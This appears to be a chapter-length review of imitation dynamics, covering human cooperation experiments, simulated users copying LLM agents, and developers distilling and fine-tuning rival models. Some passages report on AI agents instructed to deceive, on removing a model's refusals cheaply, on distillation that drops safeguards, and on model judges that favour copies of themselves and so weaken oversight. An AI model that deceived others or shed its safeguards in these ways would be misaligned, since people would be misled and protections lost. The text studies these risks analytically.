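The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment had 400 students in 25 groups of 16. Each group occupied a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in the other 10 they changed every round. Many models in which people copy successful neighbours predict that fixed neighbours help cooperation, because cooperators can form clusters and benefit one another. About 70 per cent of players cooperated at first in both versions. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the two versions.

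Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule to the decisions of players with fixed neighbours, comparing each player with the best-paid neighbour who had chosen the other action. They estimated a selection intensity β of 1.20, with an error of 0.25. Payoffs were in euros, so a player switched with a probability of about 77 per cent if that neighbour had earned €1 more, and about 23 per cent if the neighbour had earned €1 less.

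Payoffs in a round ranged from nothing to €1.60, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives an estimated β of about 1.9. In the earlier example of a safe action and a gamble, a population that copied single payoffs at this intensity would still move towards the better action. But this intensity is too strong for weak-selection formulas for fixation probabilities. With 16 people and a payoff gap of 40 cents, β times the gap times the population size is nearly 8.

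The estimate of 1.20 for β probably overstates how strongly people responded to payoffs. Cooperators mostly saw defectors who earned more, and defectors mostly saw cooperators who earned less, so any general reluctance to give up defection looks like a response to the payoff gap. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each group, β fell to 0.67 for cooperators and 0.99 for defectors. The curves also imply that with equal payoffs, cooperators would switch 53 per cent of the time and defectors 31 per cent, whereas both figures would be 50 per cent under the standard Fermi rule.

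Players often switched strategies when they had nobody to copy. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation in 25 per cent of 1,400 decisions, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection in 28 per cent of only 45. Both rates are far above the threshold from the section on unused strategies, about 6 per cent for 16 people, so models that assume players rarely experiment don't suit groups like these.

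Players may have reasons for such switches. A cooperator among cooperators may realise that defecting would pay more, and a defector may hope to restart cooperation. The second motive makes most sense when neighbours stay the same. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found no significant difference in such switching between players with fixed neighbours and those with changing ones. It became less common over time in both versions but remained substantial.

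### Where the 38 per cent comes from

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) write in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of strategic choices in experiments and leaves up to 38 per cent of strategy changes unexplained. Both figures come from Traulsen and colleagues, who give them only for the start of their experiment.

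The researchers compared 5,760 decisions with the rule "imitate the best", under which players always adopt the action that earned most among their neighbours and themselves. They then fitted a curve to the share of decisions that broke this rule. The curve starts at 38 per cent and falls by about 4 per cent of its value each round, to about 15 per cent by the last round. It averages about 25 per cent over the experiment. This share includes players who kept a less successful action as well as those who changed strategy against the rule.

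The 62 per cent of first decisions that followed the rule overstates how much people imitated, because someone who chooses between two actions by tossing a coin will also follow the rule half the time. If 38 per cent of decisions broke the rule by chance, another 38 per cent should have followed it by chance. On this reasoning, which Traulsen and colleagues use in their simulations, only 24 per cent of the first decisions were imitation. By the last round the figure was about 70 per cent.

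### Responding to what neighbours do

Even the 70 per cent may overstate how often players copied, because defection was nearly always the best-paid action in view. Cooperators in this game earn more than a defector only if they have at least two more cooperating neighbours. Players who defect for any reason therefore appear to be copying their best-paid neighbour. Grujić and colleagues point out that the share of decisions consistent with copying was almost the same as the share of players who defected.

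To see how much copying remained, they kept each player's decisions but randomly reassigned the neighbourhoods 10,000 times. Real players matched their best neighbour only slightly more often than players in the shuffled data, although the difference was statistically significant. The same test on an earlier experiment had found no significant difference.

Grujić and colleagues also described behaviour without using payoffs. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison of such experiments by Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and others as evidence that people often respond to what others do rather than what those others earn.

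Dissatisfaction with one's own earnings would also produce this pattern. With k cooperating neighbours, a cooperator gets 30k cents and a defector gets 40 + 30k cents. Either way, each extra cooperating neighbour adds 30 cents to the player's own payoff and makes the player more likely to repeat their last action, so we can't tell from these decisions whether players were responding to their neighbours' behaviour or to their own earnings. Neither explanation requires them to look at what anyone else earned. The pattern also doesn't support the replicator equation, because players had only two actions and a dissatisfied player could switch without copying anybody.

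Zheng and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as an alternative to imitation in such models. They acknowledge that it still needs more direct support from experiments, and that other models of limited rationality might reproduce the same behaviour.

Whether fixed neighbours should help cooperation depends on the rule people follow. Grujić and colleagues simulated three rules with the experiment's payoffs, including on grids much larger than the real one. Fixed neighbours affected cooperation only if people always copied the best neighbour and never experimented. When people experimented at the rate the researchers had measured, the clusters of cooperators broke up. The Fermi rule and moody conditional cooperation, both fitted to the data, gave the same level of cooperation whether neighbours were fixed or not.

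Other experiments that Grujić and colleagues review support the same conclusion. Kirchkamp and Nagel had people play on circles and in groups, and their results suggest that simple imitation may be negligible in such games. In an online experiment by Suri and Watts, the shape of the network had no significant effect on cooperation.

### Hard problems and long experience

Copying should be most useful to people who can't work out the best choice themselves. The experiment with four firms offers a partial test. In one version, players saw their rivals' outputs and profits but knew nothing about demand or costs, except that they were constant and the same for everyone. Total output averaged 96 over the last 20 periods, close to the competitive output of 99. It averaged 92 when players also knew demand and costs, but 94 when they knew neither these nor their rivals' results. Not knowing demand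 and costs can therefore raise output even when players have nobody to copy.

People may also learn whether copying works, as they did in the experiments by Schultner and colleagues. In a small market, copying the top earner lowers everyone's profits, so firms that learn this way should eventually stop copying.

Most market experiments are too short to show how behavior changes over the long run, but one lasted 1,200 periods. Output began to fall after about 100 periods and eventually dropped below the Nash level. Markets with two firms came close to the output that maximizes joint profit, and many markets with three firms also moved far in that direction. Models fitted to the players' decisions suggest that they stopped copying the most profitable rival and began punishing high output and then forgiving it. Oechssler and colleagues repeated the test with two and four firms and concluded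 that four are too many for collusion, even after 1,200 periods.

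## What happens when users copy the AI agents that earn most?

People increasingly let AI agents (programs built on large language models such as Claude or GPT) bargain, buy and use shared services for them. A user who hears that someone else's agent does better may switch to that person's model or instructions. Researchers have simulated this by having language models supply strategies for a game, measuring the payoffs, and then applying a copying rule that moves imaginary users between models or instructions. The payoffs come from what the models did, but the researchers assumed the copying and did not observe it among real users.

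### Selfish and Collective instructions

The largest of these simulations, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has 512 users. Each user has one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two kinds of instructions. Collective instructions call for strategies such as altruistic or prosocial ones, and Selfish instructions call for strategies such as self-interested or opportunistic ones. The model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program. Willis and colleagues generated 512 programs for each combination of model, instructions and game.

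The programs play 20 rounds of one of three games. In each round they cooperate or defect, knowing only how many others cooperated before.

- In the public goods game, contributing costs 1. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
- In the collective-risk game, contributing also costs 1, and everyone gains 2 if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. Defectors take twice as much, and if everyone defects in the first round nothing is left.

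In each generation, users play four games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one random other user and applies the Fermi rule with β = 1 to their total payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible total and 1 the highest. A copier takes over the other user's model and kind of instructions but draws a new program from the matching set, since users often can't see what strategy an agent follows. The model and the instructions also each change at random with probability 0.25 per cent. Willis and colleagues ran every case 100 times for 2,000 generations. These are averages over the last 100:

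| Game | Group size | Users with Collective instructions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. The 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever contributes. That group scores above zero because the worst total comes from missing the threshold by one contributor.

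In groups of 64, GPT with Selfish instructions ended up with 65 per cent of users in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. But when GPT's strategies played only each other in the public goods game, groups with a Selfish majority came close to the lowest possible welfare.

### How strongly payoffs affect copying

On this payoff scale, β = 1 makes copying only mildly sensitive to payoff gaps. The largest possible gap is 1, so the probability of copying always lies between 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, and 0.73. Apart from mutation and chance, these users therefore follow the replicator equation closely, at half speed. With two options, their rate of change differs from that of the half-speed equation by about 8 per cent at the largest gap and well under 1 per cent at a gap of 0.2.

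A nearly linear response also lets luck average out, as in Schlag's theorem. This probably explains why, in a sensitivity check, raising the number of games per generation from four to 16 changed welfare by at most 2 percentage points, even though Willis and colleagues had chosen four partly so that lucky groupings would show up in payoffs.

Selection intensity mattered more. At β = 0.25, welfare in the public goods game was 71 per cent in groups of 4 and 19 per cent in groups of 64. At β = 4, these figures were 49 and 1 per cent. Across all three games and all three values of β, welfare was at most 26 per cent in groups of 64 and at least 49 per cent in groups of 4.

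### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection. If half the users have Collective instructions, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users, but almost no groups of 64 do. Others may copy the users in these uniform groups because they do well together. More generally, cooperation depends on how much of the variation lies between groups, a principle that *The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012) applies to group size in biology. In random groups, that fraction is one divided by the group size, so it is 25 per cent for groups of four and 1.6 per cent for groups of 64.

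This can't be the whole explanation. In the public goods game, contributors get back half of their own contribution in a group of four and 3 per cent in a group of 64. They lose money on their own contribution in both cases, so an agent that always defects earns more on average than one that always contributes, whatever the group size. But many of the programs contribute only if enough others did so in the last round. A single contributor has much more influence on such programs in a group of four, which probably helps cooperation.

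The checks also cast doubt on whether copying favours Collective instructions even in small groups. If the instructions made no difference to payoffs, mutation would keep about half of users on each kind, so the Collective shares of 40 and 56 per cent are not far from what chance alone would produce. Under stronger selection (β = 4), those shares fell to 18 per cent in the public goods game and 12 per cent in the common-pool game. Welfare in the common-pool game still rose to 94 per cent, because 87 per cent of users now had Gemini with Selfish instructions, and in groups of four Gemini's strategies manage the stock well under either kind of instructions.

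### One group or many

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) keeps the group size at six and varies the population size instead. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, there is a probability p that everyone loses what they kept. The players are Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which here choose every move themselves. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games that mixed two models. They used the average payoffs from these games, and from games among copies of one model, to calculate how copying would proceed under the Fermi rule, assuming that new models rarely enter the population.

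The results follow from how the two models contribute. Gemini almost always contributes an equal share, 2 per round. Qwen usually does the same for nine rounds and then contributes nothing, which often makes the group miss the target.

In a population of six, all playing in one group, Qwen held the largest long-run share at every level of risk, from 89 per cent at p = 0.1 to 47 per cent at p = 0.9. Given the model shares that copying produced at p = 0.9, the expected rate of reaching the target was 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, playing in random groups of six, Gemini took over almost the whole population at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, and always reached the target. Qwen still prevailed at p = 0.1, where missing the target seldom leads to a loss.

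Whether users copy Qwen can depend on the size of the population. Suppose one Qwen user joins a population of Gemini users at p = 0.9. Groups with one Qwen and five Gemini players reached the target in 11 of 30 games across risk levels. At that success rate, the Qwen user can expect about 9.1 units and the Gemini users in the same group about 8.6. In a population of six, others therefore copy Qwen, even though everyone was getting 20 before it joined. In a population of 30, most Gemini users play in groups without Qwen and the Gemini average is about 18, roughly twice what the Qwen user can expect, so others have no reason to copy Qwen. The firms that copied their most profitable rival made the same mistake as the users in the population of six.

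Gemini becomes the lasting winner from a population of seven at p = 0.9 and from a population of eight at p = 0.5. But removing one of the five models can change which model wins, and the results for each mixture of models at each risk level come from only ten games.

Selection is also far stronger here than in the study by Willis and colleagues, although both use β = 1. Payoffs here run from 0 to 40 units, so β = 1 per unit corresponds to 40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huynh and colleagues also tried β = 0.1, which they call weak selection but which matches the strongest setting Willis and colleagues used. At β = 0.1, no model held more than 34 per cent of the long-run share in a population of six, but Gemini still came first in the population of 30 at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

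### Games between two agents

Cooperation does better when agents meet in lasting pairs. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) had models write whole strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then let the strategies compete in the Moran process. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models and three styles of prompt. Each population of 12 started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents. Cooperative agents took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two.

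GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive agents took over in only 2 per cent of runs with the default prompt in this study, but its Selfish strategies spread widely in groups of 64 in the study with 512 users. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying process or the population size explains such conflicting results. The number of players per game seems at least as likely an explanation. In a pair, an agent can retaliate directly against a defector, but in an anonymous group of 64, withholding a contribution punishes everybody.

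The cooperative result is also fragile. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. By chance alone, they would have taken over in 67 per cent of runs.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let agents read each other's programs. All the agents used the model Kimi-K2 but had different goals. Some simply maximised their payoff, some did so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some were told to deceive when it helped. Each pairing met in ten runs of ten rounds, and agents could rewrite their programs between rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

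In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, so the starting mix determines which one emerges from copying. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to write as a program, while the Coin Game requires harder spatial reasoning.

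### Copying the instructions themselves

In the studies described so far, copying changes how common each type is but creates no new types. Other researchers let the instructions change as they spread. In an early example, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents gave resources to one another, and the half that earned most passed on their strategies to newcomers. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell with GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, and the design couldn't separate the effect of selection from a tendency of models to make strategies more or less generous whenever they rewrite them.

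In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did arithmetic for 25 rounds and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, agents paid for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced but not for errors. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because agents that wrote less also did less of the calculation.

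When removal and copying were random, accuracy drifted up to 67 per cent, which could be due to chance, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the collapse. Copying spread whatever came with low costs, much as the useless herbal remedy spread among successful yam growers. Users who copy the cheapest agent could lose accuracy in the same way if they don't check the answers.

### Agents that choose whom to copy

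Agents can also copy one another. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave groups of ten agents a choice among 25 options with noisy rewards. In each round, agents could look at what another agent had chosen and earned, but any deliberation used up tokens from a limited budget. A simple algorithm earned more when it could observe others. With the same number of tokens, none of the three language models tested did clearly better when it could observe others than when it worked alone.

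In 93 per cent of cases, the option a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than the best one it had found alone. But groups of these agents tried fewer options, as in Rogers's argument about copiers who rely on other people's discoveries. Agents using another model sometimes spent so long deciding whom to observe that they ran out of tokens before choosing an option.

Jha and colleagues then let groups of five agents write, revise and copy instruction files for their own use. Copying still gave no clear gain in accuracy at equal cost. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, all five agents' final files usually descended from a single early revision, compared with nearly five separate ones when agents worked alone.

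Language models do not necessarily copy for the reasons that the replicator equation assumes. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that, in a search task on a network, agents copied 77 per cent of the time and human participants 54 per cent. But the agents' copying was only weakly correlated with their earnings (0.25, compared with almost 0.9 for two search algorithms), which suggests that they paid little attention to how well others were doing. *When groups attract* (2026) asked six families of models which imitation rule they preferred. They favoured one that takes both individuals and groups into account, though a stated preference is weak evidence of behaviour.

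Using such agents as stand-ins for human users would also be risky. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with agents that saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. Of the nine models, the one that matched best reproduced the early decline in cooperation and its later levelling off. However, its agents differed from one another much less than people do, and they responded differently than people do to their neighbours' cooperation.

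### From simulated users to real ones

Willis and colleagues assume that users tell each other how satisfied they are, and that satisfaction equals payoff. If copying is nearly linear in reported satisfaction, random exaggeration cancels out but a consistent bias does not. If one model's users are happier by 0.1 than their payoffs justify, perhaps because it is pleasant to talk to, it will displace a rival that earns its users 0.05 more. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) examines a similar problem among simulated scientists, who favour theories that appear successful, though a theory's apparent success can differ from its actual success.

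Satisfaction could also favour cooperation if users dislike having an agent that exploits others. That dislike would have to outweigh the extra payoff from always defecting rather than always contributing, which in the public goods game is 0.25 of the payoff range in groups of four and 0.33 in groups of 64.

The effort of switching would slow copying, and might stop it where gains are small. With 11 per cent of users on Collective instructions in public goods groups of 64, the balance between copying and mutation implies that they earned only about 0.04 less than Selfish users, and few people would go to much trouble for that. But keeping a few more users on Collective instructions would not restore welfare, because for Claude and GPT, welfare in the public goods game collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40 per cent. The effort also depends on what people change. Moving to another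 provider may mean rebuilding software, while making an agent more selfish may take one sentence. Selfish instructions could therefore spread among each provider's customers even if hardly anyone changed provider.

Choosing whom to interact with could make more difference. Suppose Collective agents always contribute and Selfish ones never do. Let each other member of a user's group share that user's kind of instructions with probability r because of deliberate matching, and otherwise be a random user. In a public goods group of n, Collective users then earn more if

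(2/n)(1 + (n − 1)r) > 1

The matching probability r has to exceed one third in groups of four and about 0.49 in groups of 64. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, where prompts spread among 50 GPT-4o agents on networks, cooperation lasted for 100 generations, but its stability depended heavily on the network.

Agents may not sort themselves this way without help. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents did not leave on their own for a richer group even when moving was free, although many of those running weaker models moved when the richer group invited them. Sometimes sorting is impossible. Willis and colleagues give the example of a shared online service that slows down for everyone when too many agents use it heavily. Its users are anonymous to one another and cannot choose the other customers.

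## Do AI developers copy whatever model performs best, and what would follow?

The simulated users in the last section copied finished agents. Companies that build models also copy, and by late 2026 they do so on a large scale. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it learns to behave like the other. In fine-tuning, a developer takes an open-weight model (one whose numerical settings anyone can download) and trains it further on new examples. Developers can also reuse a published method and do all the training themselves. For example, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1, and within days Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, began a public attempt to reproduce it.

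### Distillation by rivals

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a rival's model is more contentious. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending more than 16 million requests to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. When the White House made the same charge in April, the Chinese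 embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

The accusers have their own interests, and some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Hardly anyone could have had much experience with the model by then, so MiniMax was probably responding to the release itself or to published test scores.

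Distillers copy weaker models as well as the best one. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, then a leading model, to train Kimi K3, but its other sources included GPT-3 and GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek drew on models from four American companies. A distiller can combine what several models do well, whereas a copier in the imitation rules adopts one person's entire strategy. The result of combining models may be a new strategy, which the replicator equation can't represent.

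### Rank, price and licence

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, and concluded that the models are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. In *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they had already quoted Airbnb's reason for using Alibaba's Qwen: it is "fast and cheap".

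Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports more of the chairmen's findings. An Airbnb assistant built on Qwen handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. In the latest ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

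We would expect these figures if developers copied the best-performing models, but those models were also cheap and easy to reuse. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, current Chinese flagship models come with licences that put almost no limits on use or modification, and researchers see this as a deliberate way to speed up adoption. We can't separate the effects of rank, price and licence when the same models do well on all three. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since a single download may serve millions of customers or none.

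Performance rank alone can't explain which models developers choose. The Decoder cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that every top-ranked model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Companies that chose Chinese models were therefore usually not choosing the best model available. Many didn't need the best model. A technology executive told Axios for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can be good enough for routine work and cost up to 50 times less.

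Suppose a leading model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly and costs 5 cents per answer, while a cheap one answers 93 per cent correctly and costs a tenth of a cent. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, the leading model yields 4.7 cents per question and the cheap one 9.2 cents. If a correct answer is worth $10, the leading model yields $9.65 and the cheap one $9.30. A company that copies what pays best may therefore use the cheap model for customer service and the leading one for difficult programming. It should also be wary of copying a company that does different work, just as the farmers in Hedlund and Oyarzun's example should be wary of copying a distant farm with high profits.

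Family trees of models show how widely developers build on one another's work. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found families of very different sizes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads, and models given further general training for another 16 per cent.

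Random copying would also produce a few very large families of models, because a model that already has many descendants is more likely to have one of them picked next. Large families therefore don't by themselves show that developers copy the best models. To find out whether success matters, researchers would need to know which models each developer compared before it chose, and what scores and prices it saw. Laboratory experiments provide this kind of record, but download counts don't.

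### Looking at the top of a ranking

Pairwise proportional imitation has each person observe someone chosen at random, whereas developers can look at the top of a public ranking. This resembles copying the highest earner in the population. It also breaks the symmetry in who observes whom that Schlag's result requires, because the leaders have much less reason to watch everybody else.

Developers also see a score, which is different from the payoff they would get by using the model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how far the two can diverge on Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

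Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, and each score contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score would then be about 20 points too high on average. A developer who copied the top-ranked model would partly be copying luck, much like the safe user who always switches after seeing a gambler win.

Training, as well as luck, can distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data could raise a model's performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112 per cent in relative terms. Companies with more of this data can therefore climb the ranking without improving as much at other work. Distillation may also widen the gap between score and quality. In the April 2026 White House memo described by ASIS International, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distilled models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks.

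### When the score leaves something out

Even a perfectly accurate score may omit a trait that matters, such as how safe a model is. If developers copy in proportion to differences in score, there is a simple formula for what happens to the omitted trait. Let x_i be the share of developers using model i, s_i its score and v_i its level of the other trait. The replicator equation with scores as payoffs is

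dx_i/dt = x_i (s_i − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score. The average of the other trait is v̄ = Σ_i x_i v_i. If each model's own level of the trait stays fixed, then

dv̄/dt = Σ_i v_i x_i (s_i − s̄) = Σ_i x_i s_i v_i − s̄ v̄

The right-hand side is the covariance of s and v. Average safety therefore rises if models with higher scores tend to be safer, and falls if they tend to be less safe. George Price published a general version of this result in 1970. The same formula applied to the score itself gives the variance of the scores. Variance can't be negative, so the average score never falls as long as each model's score stays fixed.

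Consider three models with these invented figures:

| Model | Share of developers | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 20% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The average score starts at 0.69 and rises at 0.0129 per unit of time. Average safety starts at 0.79 and falls at 0.0171. Anyone who followed only the scores would see steady improvement. In the end everyone uses C, and average safety is 0.5.

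Safety falls much faster when people copy the top of the ranking. If everyone who reconsiders adopts C, and people reconsider once per unit of time on average, safety initially falls at 0.79 − 0.5 = 0.29 per unit of time, 17 times as fast as under the replicator equation. C reaches half the population after about 0.5 time units instead of 5.4.

The outcome can change if buyers also care about safety. Suppose developers compare s + wv, where w is the weight on safety. If w is below two thirds, C still takes over. Between two thirds and 1, B takes over and safety ends at 0.8, slightly above where it started. Above 1, everyone ends up with A. At w = 0.7, average safety falls slightly before rising to 0.8, so the early trend can be misleading.

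Nobody has measured w for AI models, and opinions about it differ. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to ignore security and safety for lower initial costs. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would make a model's origin affect its payoff even if buyers didn't care where it came from.

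If higher-scoring models also follow safety instructions more reliably, the covariance is positive, and copying them makes the average model safer. The formula doesn't determine the sign of the covariance, which has to be measured and can change as new models appear.

### Researchers who copy one another's caution

LaCroix and Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, an early application of imitation rules to AI, models whether caution would spread among 100 researchers who work in groups of N. Each researcher either follows an ethics guideline, giving up a fraction c of what they have, or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow it, then with probability r everyone in that group loses a fraction m of what they have. Researchers copy one another under the Fermi rule but occasionally choose at random.

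One researcher's choice affects the group's fate only if the group would otherwise be exactly one follower short. If P is the probability of that, followers earn more than the others on average when

r m P > c

Suppose half the group must follow the guideline, and the expected loss from failure, rm, is 0.5. P depends on how many researchers follow it overall, but never exceeds 0.44 in groups of four or 0.18 in groups of 20. The guideline can therefore spread only if following it costs less than about 22 per cent in the small groups, or 9 per cent in the large ones.

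LaCroix and Mohseni recommend seeking agreement in small groups, such as single laboratories, and keeping the burden of taking part low. They also warn against combining many demands in one document. They suggest voluntary membership would help, because people inclined to cooperate could then work together.

These recommendations depend on who bears the loss. In the model, a careless group suffers from its own failure, but an unsafe AI system may mostly harm people outside the laboratory that built it. If only a tenth of the harm fell on the group, the highest cost at which caution could spread in groups of four would drop from 22 per cent to about 2 per cent. Liability for harm to outsiders would raise that limit again.

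### What a copy loses or picks up

The covariance formula assumes that a copy is identical to the original, but copies of AI models usually differ from it. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences, languages and documentation recorded for related models. Related models resemble one another, but the changes from parent to offspring are fast and tend to go in the same direction. As a result, two models fine-tuned from the same parent are often more like each other than like the parent. Models that support many languages have descendants that support only English, and documentation gets shorter and more standardised.

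These changes can spread without anyone preferring them. For example, documentation may get worse across the whole population because developers who adapt a model don't bother to rewrite its description, even if badly documented models are no more popular than others.

Safeguards may disappear in a similar way. Anthropic thinks models distilled from a rival's are unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as making biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in this prediction, but the mechanism is plausible. A distilled model learns from the answers its developer requested, and MiniMax's requests concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Such data contains few examples of a model refusing a dangerous request.

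Developers can also remove protections deliberately. Bot Mutiny reports an estimate from the House investigation that it cost $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. (Zhipu is another name for Z.AI.)

Imperfect copying can make average safety fall faster. Suppose that, in the example above, every switch to a different model produces a copy with the same score as the original but 0.1 less safety. Under pairwise proportional imitation, 5.7 per cent of developers switch per unit of time at the start. This adds 0.0057 to the rate at which average safety falls, making the fall a third faster. If developers instead copy with probability equal to the other model's score, ignoring their own, 44 per cent switch and the extra loss is 0.044. Both rules give the same replicator equation for the models' shares, but copying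 errors don't cancel out, so the amount of switching affects safety even when it doesn't affect which model wins.

### Shared mistakes and hidden traits

Widespread copying could also make models fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

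Losing independent checks could greatly increase errors. If three models each get a tenth of questions wrong independently, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single model.

This doesn't show that copying caused the similarity. Models could also be similar because companies train them on much of the same internet text, and because some questions have one particularly tempting wrong answer. Comparing models known to have been distilled with otherwise similar models that weren't would provide better evidence.

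*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that a model grading other models' answers favours those whose mistakes resemble its own. If many developers distil a popular model and a ranking then uses that model as a judge, the copies will receive higher scores than they deserve. Those scores would encourage more copying, and the ranking would increasingly measure resemblance to the judge.

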